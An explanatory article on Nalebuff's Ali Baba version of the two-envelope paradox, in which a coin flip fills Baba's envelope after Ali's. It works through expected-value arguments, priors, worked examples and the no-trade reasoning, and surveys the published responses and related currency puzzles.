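# Nalebuff's Ali Baba problem: the two-envelope paradox with a coin flip

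## The coin-flip game and how it differs from the standard puzzle

Nalebuff's Ali Baba problem is a two-envelope paradox in probability and decision theory. Two people, Ali and Baba, each hold an envelope of money, and each seems to have good reason to want the other's. The economist Barry Nalebuff posed the problem in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1988 and answered it a year later in a column, *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*. It differs from the best-known version of the paradox in the order in which the money goes into the envelopes, and that order affects who, if anyone, stands to gain from a swap.

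### The rules and the two arguments

A referee puts a hidden amount of money in an envelope and gives it to Ali. The referee then flips a fair coin and fills a second envelope for Baba, with twice Ali's amount if the coin lands heads or half if it lands tails. Both players know the procedure, but neither sees the coin. Each may look privately in his or her own envelope, and they may then trade envelopes if both agree. The need for agreement affects whether it is wise even to offer a trade.

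The case for swapping is based on expected value, the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. *Notiser* (1986), a page of notices in the Swedish philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, gives the example of a lottery with three tickets and one prize of 75 kronor. Each ticket has an expected value of 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 75 = 25 kronor. Nalebuff assumes that the players are risk-neutral, meaning that they prefer whichever option has the higher expected value.

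Suppose Ali finds $10. The coin was fair, so Baba is equally likely to have $5 or $20, and his envelope holds $12.50 on average. She expects to gain $2.50, or 25 percent, by swapping.

Baba now looks in his envelope and finds an amount X. He reasons that Ali is equally likely to have half of X or double it, so her envelope is worth 0.5 × X/2 + 0.5 × 2X = 1.25X. He too expects to gain 25 percent by switching, which is $5 if he has found $20 and $1.25 if he has found $5.

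But a swap only moves money from one player to the other. If Baba has $20, Ali gains $10 and Baba loses $10; if Baba has $5, Ali loses $5 and Baba gains it. Two people with different information can sometimes both expect to profit from the same trade without either making a mistake, but here each player expects a profit whatever amount he finds in his envelope, which is much harder to explain.

Lawrence Waldman, a reader who wrote to Nalebuff, thought there was nothing to explain because the percentages do not cancel when two people exchange unequal amounts. Trading $10 for $20 is a gain of 100 percent for one player and a loss of 50 percent for the other, so each gains 25 percent on average. Nalebuff accepted that this arithmetic describes the players' position before they look. But once Ali knows that she has $10, her 25 percent is $2.50, and Baba can likewise convert his percentage into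 dollars, so the contradiction returns in dollar terms.

So both players seem to have a reason to swap. In some descriptions of the game, only Ali does, but that is a resolution of the puzzle, not part of its setup.

A prior is the set of probabilities a player gives to the possible amounts before looking in an envelope. In this game the prior concerns Ali's amount, since the coin settles the rest. A posterior is the set of probabilities the player holds after looking in his or her own envelope. Ali's odds are even because the referee flipped the coin after filling her envelope, so the amount she finds carries no information about how it landed. Baba's posterior depends on his prior as well as on the coin, so the coin alone cannot guarantee him even odds.

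### The standard version

In the standard version, the referee fixes two amounts, one twice the other, and then hands out the envelopes at random, so neither amount depends on a coin flip. In *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, Gill (2021) sets out the usual argument for swapping in twelve steps. If your envelope holds A, the argument goes, A is equally likely to be the smaller or the larger amount, so the other envelope holds 2A or A/2 with equal probability. That averages 5A/4, so you should swap. After swapping, you can call your new amount B and repeat the argument, which sends you back to your original envelope, and so on forever.

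Swapping unopened envelopes is clearly pointless here. Gill stresses that the problem is to find what is wrong with the argument for swapping, and he thinks the answer depends on what the arguer was trying to calculate. Philosophers tend to assume it was the overall average amount in the other envelope. In that case the probabilities of one half are right, but the amounts are wrong because "A" stands for a smaller sum, on average, when your envelope is the smaller one. Probabilists tend to assume it was the average amount in the other envelope given a particular amount in yours, which makes the probabilities the mistake and the amounts correct.

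Gill proves that they must be wrong for at least some amounts. If the averages are finite, an envelope must hold more on average when it is the larger of the two than when it is the smaller, so the amount in it cannot be independent of whether it is the larger. Gill then extends the result to any genuine probability distribution.

In the coin-flip version, Ali's argument holds on both readings, because her amount has the same average whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the odds are even whatever amount she finds. The two games differ because Ali is entitled to the 25 percent calculation for every possible amount, which no player in the standard version is.

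The names "Ali" and "Baba" do not show which game an author means. Yi, for instance, uses them for the two envelopes in the standard version in *The Two-envelope Paradox With No Probability*.

### Three ways of filling the envelopes

The effect of the filling order is easiest to see with the players' envelopes still closed. The table uses $10 as the starting amount.

| How the referee fills the envelopes | Ali's average | Baba's average | Baba's average divided by Ali's |
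|---|---|---|---|
| Ali's first, with $10; a coin puts $20 or $5 in Baba's | $10 | $12.50 | 5/4 |
| Baba's first, with $10; a coin puts $20 or $5 in Ali's | $12.50 | $10 | 4/5 |
| $10 and $20, handed out at random | $15 | $15 | 1 |

The ratios stay the same if the starting amount varies from game to game, provided its average is finite. If Ali's envelope is filled first and holds m on average, Baba's holds an average of ½ × 2m + ½ × m/2 = 5m/4. With a shuffled pair whose smaller amount averages m, each player's envelope holds 3m/2 on average.

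In every row Baba is exactly as likely to have double Ali's amount as to have half of it. Even odds of double or half therefore do not settle whether a swap is worth making. MathPages' *Ordered Envelopes*, which compares these same procedures, pushes the point further. Let the referee put 2X in one player's envelope and X in the other's with probability one half, and otherwise qX and 2qX, where q is any positive number. The second envelope is still equally likely to hold half or double the first, but the ratio of its average to the first one's is

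(1 + 2q) / (2 + q).

When q = 1, this is the shuffled pair, and the ratio is 1. When q = 2, the first envelope always holds 2X, as if the referee had filled it before flipping a coin, and the ratio is 5/4. When q = 1/2, the ratio is 4/5. The ratio approaches 2 as q grows and 1/2 as q shrinks towards 0. A player who knows only that the odds are even cannot tell what the ratio is within that range.

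If the player is given one of the two envelopes at random, it has the same average value as the other, however the envelopes were filled. *The Two-Envelope Problem* (Tyler, 2014), a master's thesis in operations research, lists five procedures. In one of them, the referee puts half or double the first envelope's amount in the second, then gives the player one of the two at random. If the first envelope holds $10, the player's envelope and the other one are each worth $11.25 on average. Ali's advantage in Nalebuff's game thus requires both that her envelope was filled first and that she knows it was.

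### Which amount to hold fixed

Both 25 percent arguments hold one envelope's amount fixed and let the other vary. Several philosophers have asked when that is legitimate, mostly with the standard version in mind. In 1992 the logician Raymond Smullyan sharpened the question by removing probability. He gave two arguments, quoted by Yi, about a player who is going to swap. In the first, if n is the number of dollars you hold, you will gain n if you gain and lose n/2 if you lose, so the possible gain is greater than the possible loss. In the second, if d is the difference between the envelopes, you will gain d if you gain and lose d if you lose, so the possible gain and loss are equal.

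In *The non-probabilistic two envelope paradox* (2002), Chase reads these "ifs" as counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had chance gone the other way. Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20, and chance determined that you were handed the $10. Had it gone the other way, you would be holding $20 and the other envelope would contain $10, so neither would contain $5. On this reading Smullyan's second argument is the correct one, because the two amounts stay the same and only which one you hold changes. In *A Tale of Two Envelopes* (2007), Katz and Olin also trace the mistake in one formulation of the standard argument to a fallacy of conditional reasoning. In another formulation, they find that the cases considered do not cover all the possibilities.

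In the coin-flip version, the chance event is a coin flip that happens after Ali's envelope has been filled. If Ali has $10 and Baba has $20, the opposite toss would have left Ali with $10 and Baba with $5. The coin affects only Baba's amount, so it is correct to hold Ali's fixed but not Baba's.

Yi disagrees with Chase about Smullyan's puzzle. He sees no need for counterfactuals, and he thinks both of Smullyan's arguments fail at the last step. If the envelope he calls Ali holds $10 and the other, Baba, in fact holds more, then on his account it is true that *if* Ali holds more the difference is $5, and also true that *if* Ali holds more the difference is $10. So "the amount you will lose, if you lose" doesn't refer to a single number, and can't be compared with anything. Yi may well be right about the bare description of two envelopes, one containing twice as much as the other. But that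 description leaves out how the player came to have one of them, which a player usually needs to know to decide whether to swap, so Chase's reading is more useful for that decision.

*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) gives a condition, checkable by calculation, under which it is safe to compare the envelopes by measuring both in units of some quantity. The possibilities are divided into cases in which each envelope holds a constant number of units, and the comparison is safe if the unit has the same finite, non-zero average in every case. In the standard version, "the amount in my envelope" does not meet this condition. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, that amount is $10 in one case and $20 in the other. The total meets the condition because it is $30 in both cases.

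Applying the same test to Nalebuff's game reverses the result. Ali's amount passes because it has the same average after heads as after tails. The total fails because, if Ali starts with $10, it is $30 after heads and $15 after tails. Yet the answer Nalebuff received most often from readers holds the total fixed at Z. It gives each player one third or two thirds of Z with equal probability, and concludes that each expects Z/2 and has no reason to trade. Nalebuff replied that this cannot help players who have already looked, but he accepted that it explains why they should not trade beforehand. Even that seems to concede too much for the coin-flip version. The unopened envelopes are worth $10 and $12.50 on average, so Ali would like to trade, and a trade fails to happen only if Baba refuses.

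This isn't enough for Baba to decide what to do after he looks in his envelope. If he sees $20, he needs the probability that Ali has $10 rather than $40, and he needs a prior to calculate it.

### Where the puzzle came from

Waldman also pointed Nalebuff to an early precursor of the puzzle in Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* (1942). Two men each claim to have the finer necktie. A third person decides, and the winner must give his tie to the loser as consolation. Each man reasons that he may lose a tie whose worth he knows but may also win a better one, so the game favours him. Kraitchik restated the puzzle with purses, where whoever has more pennies gives them all to the other, and showed that the game is fair if every number of pennies up to some maximum is equally likely. Martin Gardner retold the puzzle in *Aha! Gotcha* (1982). He complained that Kraitchik's answer does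 not show what is wrong with the players' reasoning, and admitted that he could not show it simply either.

Another ancestor is a card game that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 and credited to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In an infinite pack, one card has 0 and 1 on its two sides, ten cards have 1 and 2, a hundred have 2 and 3, and so on. Two players see opposite sides of a card drawn at random, and the one who sees the higher number wins. A player who sees 2 knows that the other side is 1 on ten cards and 3 on a hundred, and so puts the chance of winning at one in eleven. The other player reasons the same way, so both would rather swap sides.

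The envelope version came later and spread largely by word of mouth. According to Gill, the statistician Sandy Zabell heard the problem from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation and named this class of puzzles the "exchange paradox". Zabell published on it in 1988, but it was already circulating by then. The notice in Filosofisk tidskrift presented the standard version in 1986. According to the notice, the editors got it from Wlodek Rabinowicz in Uppsala, who got it from Peter Gärdenfors in Lund, who got it from Zabell. Nalebuff heard it from the economist Hal Varian, who had also got it from Zabell. Nalebuff posed the problem in his spring 1988 column, and the answers followed in the winter 1989 issue. There he calls the game without a coin toss the "original" version and moves between the two games while discussing his readers' solutions, so it is worth checking which game a given argument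 is about.

Nalebuff's later column, *The Arbitrage Mirage, Wait Watchers, and More*, applies the puzzle to currencies. A franc is worth one pound today and in six months will be worth either two pounds or half a pound, with equal probability. A Frenchman who buys a pound and an Englishman who buys a franc each seem to expect a 25 percent profit. Nalebuff measures the outcomes in loaves of bread, with each currency buying one loaf today. If only French prices change, a pound will still buy one loaf, while a franc will buy either two loaves or half a loaf. The pound then behaves like Ali's envelope and the franc like Baba's, and only the Englishman gains by trading. If instead prices double in exactly one of the two countries, with each equally likely, one currency will buy a loaf and the other half a loaf. As with a shuffled pair of envelopes, each currency is then worth three quarters of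 a loaf on average, and neither man gains by trading.

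## The view that Ali should swap and Baba should not

Lee (2013), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, calls the view that the envelope filled by the coin flip is better the "common belief", and argues against it for envelopes whose expected values are infinite. The belief is well founded when the expected values are finite. The clearest case for it is a forced swap, in which one player can exchange the envelopes without the other's agreement.

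Suppose Ali may take Baba's envelope and leave him hers. Whatever amount she has, his envelope is equally likely to hold twice or half as much, so she should swap every time. She doesn't need to look in her envelope or have an opinion about how much money the referee tends to hand out. Baba can't refuse, so his reasoning makes no difference to hers.

If Baba can force the swap, he should not do so before opening his envelope. His envelope holds 5/4 as much as Ali's on average, so swapping would reduce his expected amount by a fifth. It is harder to say whether he should swap after looking.

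### What Baba's amount tells him about the coin

Let f(x) be the prior probability that Ali's envelope holds x, and suppose the possible amounts are separate sums, such as whole numbers of dollars. Baba can find X in two ways. Either Ali has X/2 and the coin landed heads, which has probability ½ f(X/2), or she has 2X and it landed tails, which has probability ½ f(2X). The halves cancel, which leaves

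P(Ali has 2X | Baba has X) = f(2X) / [f(X/2) + f(2X)].

Nalebuff gives this formula and credits the argument behind it to Zabell, who pointed out that gains and losses need not be equally likely for every amount Baba might see. Steven Lippman of UCLA was the first of Nalebuff's readers to send in the argument. Lippman argues that Baba is wrong to believe that the amount he sees has no bearing on whether he holds the larger sum.

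A fair coin is compatible with uneven odds for Baba. Averaged over everything Baba might find, the probability that Ali has double is one half, but at a particular X it is one half only if f(X/2) = f(2X). For Baba to have even odds at $20, for example, Ali must have been as likely to start with $10 as with $40. Even odds at every amount would require $10, $40, $160, $640 and so on without end to be equally likely, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1.

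But Baba would gain X or lose X/2 by swapping, so a swap is worth making whenever the probability that Ali has double is more than one third, even if it is less than one half.

To work out that probability, Baba needs some idea of how the referee behaves. According to Gill, in Zabell's version of the problem a third person fills the envelopes in an unspecified way, so the players' beliefs about that person affect what they should do. In Nalebuff's game, the coin lets Ali decide without such beliefs, but Baba still needs them. If Baba finds $1,000 and thinks the referee was much more likely to give Ali $500 than $2,000, he should conclude that the coin probably landed heads.

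### A game with four possible amounts

Suppose the referee gives Ali $10, $20, $40 or $80, each with probability one quarter, and both players know this. With the coin flip, there are eight equally likely deals. The table sorts them by what Baba finds.

| Baba finds | Probability | Ali has | Baba's average change if he swaps | Change according to the 25 percent argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1/8 | $10 | +$5 | +$1.25 |
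| $10 | 1/8 | $20 | +$10 | +$2.50 |
| $20 | 1/4 | $10 or $40 | +$5 | +$5 |
| $40 | 1/4 | $20 or $80 | +$10 | +$10 |
| $80 | 1/8 | $40 | −$40 | +$20 |
| $160 | 1/8 | $80 | −$80 | +$40 |

Baba's 25 percent argument gives the right answer only when he has $20 or $40. When he has $5 or $10, it understates his gain from swapping, because Ali is certain to have double. When he has $80 or $160, Ali is certain to have half, so he would lose by swapping, although the argument implies a gain.

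Ali's envelope holds $37.50 on average and Baba's holds $46.875. If Baba always swaps, he loses an average of $9.375 a game, although swapping gains him money on average at four of the six amounts he might find. Ali expects to gain $2.50, $5, $10 or $20 by swapping, depending on the amount in her envelope, and those four gains also average $9.375.

Both players average over the same eight deals, but they group them differently. For each amount Ali can have, there is one deal in which Baba has double that amount and one in which he has half. Grouping the deals by Baba's amount gives such pairs only at $20 and $40. The other four deals are unpaired, including the two in which Baba would lose the most by swapping.

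If Baba can force a swap and knows the prior, he does best to swap at $40 or less and keep anything larger. That gives him $52.50 on average, compared with $46.875 if he always keeps his envelope. So the common view is right about Ali at every amount, but right about Baba only when he hasn't looked or has found a large sum.

Some of Nalebuff's readers argued that Baba should never want to trade. They reasoned that Baba can see that Ali's calculation is sound, and since her gain is his loss, he must expect to lose 25 percent. Nalebuff objected that this doesn't hold at every amount, because Baba is certain to gain if he finds the smallest possible sum, which is $5 in the four-amount game. Ali, with $10, does expect to gain $2.50, but only because she also counts the case in which Baba has $20.

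### Holding the total fixed

Nalebuff's readers answered that the total is fixed and each player has an equal chance of holding one third or two thirds of it. This fits the standard version with the envelopes closed. Whether the referee shuffles $10 and $20, $20 and $40, or $40 and $80, each player is equally likely to get the smaller or the larger amount.

In the coin-flip version, the answer fails even before anyone looks. In the four-amount game, the total can be $15, $30, $60, $120 or $240. The readers were right about the three middle totals. If the total is $60, for example, Ali is as likely to have $20 as $40. But if the total is $15, Ali must have $10 and Baba $5, and if it is $240, Ali must have $80 and Baba $160. Baba is $5 behind in the first case and $80 ahead in the second, a net gain of $75. Averaged over the eight possible deals, that is $9.375, which is his entire advantage.

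Each player's share of the total averages one half, but the total averages $112.50 after heads and $56.25 after tails, so Baba gets the larger share when there is more to divide.

The fixed-total answer can also fail in the standard version once the players look in their envelopes. Nalebuff points out that it then works only if a player learns nothing about the total from the amount he sees. With the shuffled pairs above, a player who finds $10 knows that the total is $30 and that he should swap.

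### Gains in percentages and in currencies

Waldman's point that percentages don't cancel holds for any unequal trade. If one player has a and the other has a larger sum b, a trade changes their holdings by the fractions b/a − 1 and a/b − 1. These add up to (b − a)²/ab, which is always positive. When b is twice a, the sum is 50 percent, an average of 25 percent each.

The four-amount game supports his view. By always swapping, Baba doubles his money at $5 and $10, gains an average of 25 percent at $20 and $40, and loses half at $80 and $160. Weighted by probability, his average gain is exactly 25 percent, yet he loses an average of $9.375 a game. The large percentage gains come on small sums, so the percentage is accurate but useless to a player who wants dollars.

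Nalebuff replies that players who have looked can turn the 25 percent into dollars. That is fair, but the table shows that when Baba finds $80, the $20 he expects to gain by swapping is really a loss of $40.

Nalebuff's franc-and-pound puzzle, which he got from Morton Davis of the City College of New York, rests on the same mistake. When only French prices are uncertain, the Frenchman's profit from buying a pound exists only in francs. The Englishman who buys a franc makes a real gain of 25 percent, but it comes from holding the franc rather than from trading. Nalebuff notes that a Frenchman who keeps his franc makes the same gain.

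Economists know a more general form of this puzzle as Siegel's paradox, after Jeremy Siegel, who described it in 1972. It concerns forward exchange rates, which are set today for currency to be exchanged later. Suppose a dollar will be worth either two marks or half a mark, with equal probability. At a forward rate of one mark to the dollar, a German buying dollars and an American buying marks each expect to make 25 percent in their own currency. Raising the rate to 1.25 marks removes the German's expected profit but increases the American's to 56.25 percent. Whenever the future rate is uncertain, at least one side expects a profit at any forward rate.

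Edlin (2002), in *Forward Discount Bias, Nalebuff's Envelope Puzzle, and the Siegel Paradox*, uses the envelopes to distinguish real currency profits from illusory ones. He uses the standard version of the puzzle, so for him Ali's 5/4 is a mistake. Her envelope is a poor unit of measurement because it holds less when she doubles her money. Currency profits are illusory in the same way if they come from inflation. An American who spent a dollar on marks gets back two dollars if American prices have doubled and half a dollar if they have not. On average, he can buy no more than if he had kept the dollar.

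They can also be real. Edlin imagines an economy in which the only goods are American and German wine. Most people are fickle and get twice as much from whichever wine comes into fashion, and each is equally likely to do so. A fashionable bottle will therefore trade for two unfashionable ones. A few loyal Americans would as soon have one American bottle as ten German ones. A loyal American who exchanges an American bottle for a German one today can expect to turn it into 1.25 American bottles later, and since an American bottle is worth the same to him whatever the fashion, the gain is real. (If enough loyal traders do this, Edlin shows, they move the forward rate against themselves until the gain disappears.)

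In the coin-flip version, Ali is in the loyal American's position, since she has $10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. But loyal Americans and loyal Germans can profit at the same time because they want different wines. Ali and Baba both want dollars, so one can gain only what the other loses.

### Whether Baba's reasoning is as good as Ali's

Gerville-Réache (2014), in *Why do we change whatever amount we found in the first envelope*, denies that the players' positions differ. He argues that if Ali finds X, she can rationally estimate Baba's envelope at 5X/4, and that if Baba finds Y, he can just as rationally estimate Ali's at 5Y/4. He concludes that both should swap. The two estimates add up to more money than there is, but Gerville-Réache sees no inconsistency because they rest on different information.

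He is right that the estimates need not add up to the actual total. If Ali has $20 and Baba has $40 in the four-amount game, Ali correctly estimates Baba's envelope at $25 and Baba correctly estimates Ali's at $50, although the two envelopes hold only $60. But if Baba has $80, he would estimate Ali's envelope at $100 by the same reasoning, when it is certain to hold $40.

Gerville-Réache could reply that Baba doesn't know the prior in the original puzzle. Gerville-Réache treats the even odds as an estimate made under uncertainty, and says that once a player knows an amount, he no longer needs to assign probabilities to it. But Baba still doesn't know Ali's amount. Even if he doesn't know the prior, always swapping will lose him a fifth of his money on average, whatever method the referee uses, as long as the average is finite.

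Gerville-Réache describes a series of repeated games in which his 5/4 would be correct. The organiser puts x in one envelope, then half or double that amount in the other, and the player takes one at random. Gerville-Réache counts only the games in which the player's envelope holds x. In all of those games the organiser filled the player's envelope first, so they justify Ali's estimate but not Baba's.

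### Whether Baba should ignore what he finds

In *Variations on the Two Envelopes Problem*, Tsikogiannopoulos (2014) assumes that the players have no prior beliefs about the amounts, and concludes that Ali should ask to trade and Baba should ask to keep his envelope, whether or not they have looked inside. He argues that because Baba doesn't know the amount the referee started with, Baba should disregard the amount he sees and call Ali's amount X. By swapping, Baba loses X after heads and gains X/2 after tails, for an average loss of X/4.

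This is sound for a closed envelope. For an open one, Tsikogiannopoulos offers a second calculation in which Baba has found 100 euros and Ali is equally likely to have 200 or 50. The ordinary average is a gain of 25 euros for Baba. Tsikogiannopoulos calls that a mistake and divides each change by the amount in Ali's envelope:

½ × 100/200 − ½ × 50/50 = −¼.

Dividing by Ali's amount makes a euro count four times as much when she has 50 as when she has 200, and a player who just wants more euros has no reason to weight them that way. Ali's amount was a safe unit before Baba looked because its average was the same after heads and after tails. Now that he has seen 100 euros, her amount is 50 after heads and 200 after tails. If heads and tails are still equally likely, he should swap.

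If Baba follows this advice in the four-amount game, he keeps his envelope even when it holds $5 and Ali is certain to have $10. By always keeping, he wins an average of $5.625 less per game than he would with the best policy.

A different prior wouldn't make the advice correct, because if the possible amounts are discrete, every prior includes some amount at which Baba should swap. He would never expect to gain by swapping only if f(X/2) were at least twice f(2X) at every X he might find. If Ali might have $40, she would then have to be at least twice as likely to have $10, at least four times as likely to have $2.50, and so on without end, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

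The best defence of Tsikogiannopoulos is that Baba may have no prior to use. In *Rationality applied*, Hoffmann (2022) reports a similar objection by the philosophers Graham Priest and Greg Restall to Bayesian solutions of the standard version. They argue that a player who finds $10 cannot give $5 and $20 a probability of one half each, because the referee may have been certain to use $5 and $10, or certain to use $10 and $20. Without information about the prior, the player cannot compute a posterior. In the coin-flip version, this objection applies to Baba but not to Ali, whose odds come from the coin. It counts equally against Gerville-Réache's even odds and those in Tsikogiannopoulos's second calculation.

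If Baba knew nothing about the likely amounts, keeping would be a reasonable default, since always keeping gives him more on average than always swapping under any prior with a finite average. But few players know so little. For example, if Baba finds one cent, he knows that Ali can't have half a cent, so Ali must have two cents and Baba should swap.

Tsikogiannopoulos himself gives a case where information about Baba's amount reverses the advice. The possible amounts form a doubling series, such as $10, $20, $40 and $80, and the referee assures both players that Baba's is neither the smallest nor the largest. With those amounts, Baba must have $20 or $40, so he expects to gain $7.50 by swapping and Ali expects to lose $7.50. If Baba knows the series and finds $20 in his envelope, he knows more than the referee's assurance would tell him, so it is hard to see why he should ignore that information.

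Tsikogiannopoulos disagrees with Nalebuff's conclusion that neither player can expect to profit from a trade. But the 25 percent gain he calculates for Ali assumes that the exchange happens whatever amount Baba finds. Under Nalebuff's rules, which Tsikogiannopoulos also adopts, Baba can refuse. In the four-amount game he would refuse at $80 and $160, when Ali has the most to gain.

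## The view that neither should offer to trade

Nalebuff's rules let the players swap if and only if both ask to. Under those rules, he concludes that Ali and Baba will never trade, which is a stronger conclusion than the common view.

### What Ali can learn from Baba's agreement

Suppose Ali has x and asks to trade. Let p be the probability that Baba agrees if he has 2x, and q the probability that he agrees if he has x/2. Her expected gain from asking is

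½ × p × x − ½ × q × x/2 = (x/4)(2p − q).

If Baba always agrees, p and q are both 1, and Ali's expected gain is the familiar 25 percent. If Baba is less than half as likely to agree when he has 2x as when he has x/2, Ali loses money on average by offering to trade.

Baba's amount, unlike Ali's, carries information about which envelope holds more, so Baba has reason to be choosier with some amounts than with others. Ali can therefore learn something from Baba's answer. Samet, Samet and Schmeidler (2003) prove in *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles* that at least one of two uncertain amounts must carry such information, unless it is fixed in advance which amount is larger.

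Take the four-amount game again, in which Ali has $10, $20, $40 or $80, and suppose Baba agrees to trade whenever he would expect to gain from a forced swap, which is when he has $40 or less. If Ali has $40, Baba is equally likely to have $20 or $80 before he answers. He would refuse with $80, so if he agrees, he has $20 and she loses $20. If she has $80, he agrees only when he has $40, and she loses $40. If she asks every time, she loses an average of $5.625 a game, which is 15 percent of her average holding. She should ask only with $10 or $20, because then he agrees whether he has double or half her amount.

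Nalebuff used the same point against the readers who thought Baba must expect to lose whatever Ali expects to gain. Ali's gain depends on what Baba decides, so he can't treat it as given while he is still deciding.

### Refusals from the top down

Ali can adjust to Baba's refusals, and Baba can anticipate that she will. Hal Varian was the first to work through this reasoning from an upper limit downward. Edward Norton, then a graduate student at MIT, sent Nalebuff the details.

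Suppose Ali's envelope cannot hold more than A. If Baba has more than A/2, Ali can't have double that, so she must have half, and he refuses. Now suppose Ali has more than A/4. If Baba has double her amount, he has more than A/2 and will refuse. He will trade only if he has half, so she refuses too. Baba can work this out, and therefore refuses with anything above A/8, which leads Ali to refuse above A/16, and so on. The threshold halves at each step, so it eventually falls below any positive amount. (Norton has Baba refuse at exactly A/2 as well, but there Ali might have A, so the first step covers only larger amounts.)

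With the four amounts above, A is $80 and the argument takes four steps.

| Step | Who refuses | With | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baba | $80 or $160 | Ali must have half as much |
| 2 | Ali | $40 or $80 | If Baba had double, he would refuse |
| 3 | Baba | $20 or $40 | If Ali had double, she would refuse |
| 4 | Ali | $10 or $20 | If Baba had double, he would refuse |

Ali now refuses to trade at every amount she can have. Baba would still trade if he had $5 or $10, because he would be certain that Ali had double. But Ali would then have $10 or $20 and would refuse, so no trade takes place.

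No trade happens, then, even though the players sometimes want one. Baba has $5 or $10 in a quarter of all games, and he should offer to trade when he does, since he can only gain. Ali would force a swap at any amount if she could, but she doesn't ask because Baba would agree only when he had less than she did. It is therefore correct that they never trade, but "neither should offer" is slightly too strong when there is a smallest amount.

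Not offering to trade also protects against the other player's mistakes. Once Baba has worked through the steps, Ali loses nothing by offering to trade her $80, because he will refuse. But she gains nothing either, and if he has $40 and accepts by mistake, she loses $40.

The players need not agree on how likely each amount is, because each refusal avoids a trade that could only lose money. They also need not agree on the exact limit. Nalebuff imagines that one player thinks the amount must be below 1,000 and the other thinks it must be below 3,000. He writes that both then agree on 1,000, but the limit that both accept is 3,000. The players do need to know that they both accept some limit. If Ali doesn't know whether Baba believes in any limit, she can't count on him to refuse the first trade.

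### Two players with the same prior

Another argument, which Nalebuff credits to the economist John Geanakoplos, does not need the limit but requires a shared prior. If both players want to trade no matter what they find, they should be willing to trade before they look. At that point they have the same prior and no private information, so they agree on each envelope's expected value. If those values are finite, the players cannot both expect to gain by trading.

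The argument also covers players who ask to trade at some amounts and not at others. A sensible Ali asks at a given amount only if she doesn't expect to lose, so her average gain over all the deals in which both players ask is at least zero. The same is true of Baba. But Baba gains whatever Ali loses, so both averages must be exactly zero, and neither player expects a profit at any amount. If there is a largest amount that anyone ever trades, even break-even trades are impossible, because the player who has it would always get half in return.

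*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models how two people might discover this by talking. A person's willingness to accept a bet reveals something about what that person knows. The two people must share a prior, and what each can observe must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end (Geanakoplos, 1992, *Common Knowledge*). Under those conditions, just discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

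For example, suppose Ali has $20 and Baba has $40, and each says in turn whether a swap looks attractive. Baba says yes, since he expects to gain $10. Ali now knows that Baba doesn't have $80 or $160, but she still thinks he is equally likely to have $10 or $40, so she says yes too. If she had $80, she would have said no, because she would have known from Baba's answer that he had $40. Baba therefore knows that she has $20, not $80, and he withdraws.

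Both players still agree that Baba's envelope is worth more, so before they look, Ali would like to trade and Baba would not. The shared prior rules out a trade that benefits both players, but one can gain at the other's expense. Ali can therefore be right to force a swap, even though she should not expect to get one by asking.

### Tsikogiannopoulos's two answers

Tsikogiannopoulos advises Ali to ask for a trade and Baba to keep his envelope. In his example, Ali finds 100 euros and Baba finds 200, and he puts Ali's expected profit at 25 euros. But if Baba follows the advice, he never agrees to trade, so p, q and Ali's expected profit are all zero.

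If both players follow Tsikogiannopoulos's advice, they don't trade, just as Nalebuff concludes. The only practical disagreement is therefore over whether Ali should offer to trade. Offering does no harm if Baba always keeps his envelope, and it is profitable if Baba always agrees. But if Baba agrees only when his envelope holds a small amount, Ali can lose money by offering.

When the players know the limits, Tsikogiannopoulos reaches Nalebuff's answer himself. He uses a brain-teaser, citing *Thinking Strategically* (1991) by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff. Two winners of a logic competition receive cheques for between 50 and 1,600 euros, one worth twice the other. Baba finds 100 euros, and each winner secretly tells the organiser whether he wants to exchange. If Baba considers only that the other cheque may be worth 50 or 200 euros, he expects to gain 25 euros by exchanging. But a winner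 with 1,600 would refuse, so one with 800 should refuse too, and by the same reasoning so should one with 400 and one with 200. If the other winner accepts, his cheque must be worth 50, so Baba should not ask to exchange.

Tsikogiannopoulos calls this approach game-theoretic and his earlier ones probabilistic, and applies it to both the coin-flip and standard versions. He adds that Baba may still have an interest in an exchange. If the other player had to agree, Baba should ask for one.

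This difference between a forced swap and a swap by consent matters just as much in Tsikogiannopoulos's earlier cases, where either player can also refuse. Those cases differ only in that the players don't know the limits, so Ali can't work out exactly where the refusals begin. But she still has reason to doubt the full 25 percent if she suspects that Baba is warier of trading large amounts.

### Trust in the other player's reasoning

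If Baba has $160, he can refuse to trade without trusting anyone. If Ali has $80, she can refuse if she trusts Baba to refuse with $160. With $10, she refuses only because she expects Baba to have followed the three earlier steps. If the limit on her envelope were $1 million, she would need eighteen steps to conclude that she should refuse with $10.

She may reasonably doubt that Baba has reasoned that far. In the four-amount game, if she has $10, she knows that he would accept if he had $5. By the formula above, she should ask to trade if she thinks it more likely than not that he would also accept if he had $20.

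In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2012) tested how people behave when a similar chain of reasoning applies. They write that the two-envelope puzzle inspired their design, citing Nalebuff and especially Geanakoplos's 1992 article. Three traders in turn can buy an asset they all know is worthless. The first price is a random power of ten, and each later price is ten times the one before. Each trader starts with one euro, and an outside financier pays the rest of the price and takes a proportionate share of the proceeds. A trader who buys and resells ends up with 10 euros, one who buys and cannot resell ends up with nothing, and one who declines keeps the euro.

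The traders don't know their place in the sequence, but the price gives them a clue, much as the amount in Baba's envelope does. If the first price has a cap, a trader who sees a price of 100 times the cap must be last and should decline. The previous trader should foresee this and decline too, and so on down to the lowest price.

The experiment involved 234 business students at the University of Toulouse, each of whom played once. Moinas and Pouget capped the first price at 1, 100 or 10,000, or set no cap. Only 3 of the 29 students who knew they were last bought the asset, so nearly all of them managed the first step. But where there was a cap, 77 percent of those who saw a price of 1 or 10 bought, although the step-by-step argument implies that they should have declined. Where there was no cap, everyone who saw those prices bought, as did 54 percent of those who might have been last. (Without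 a cap, buying can be rational, because no trader is ever sure to be last.)

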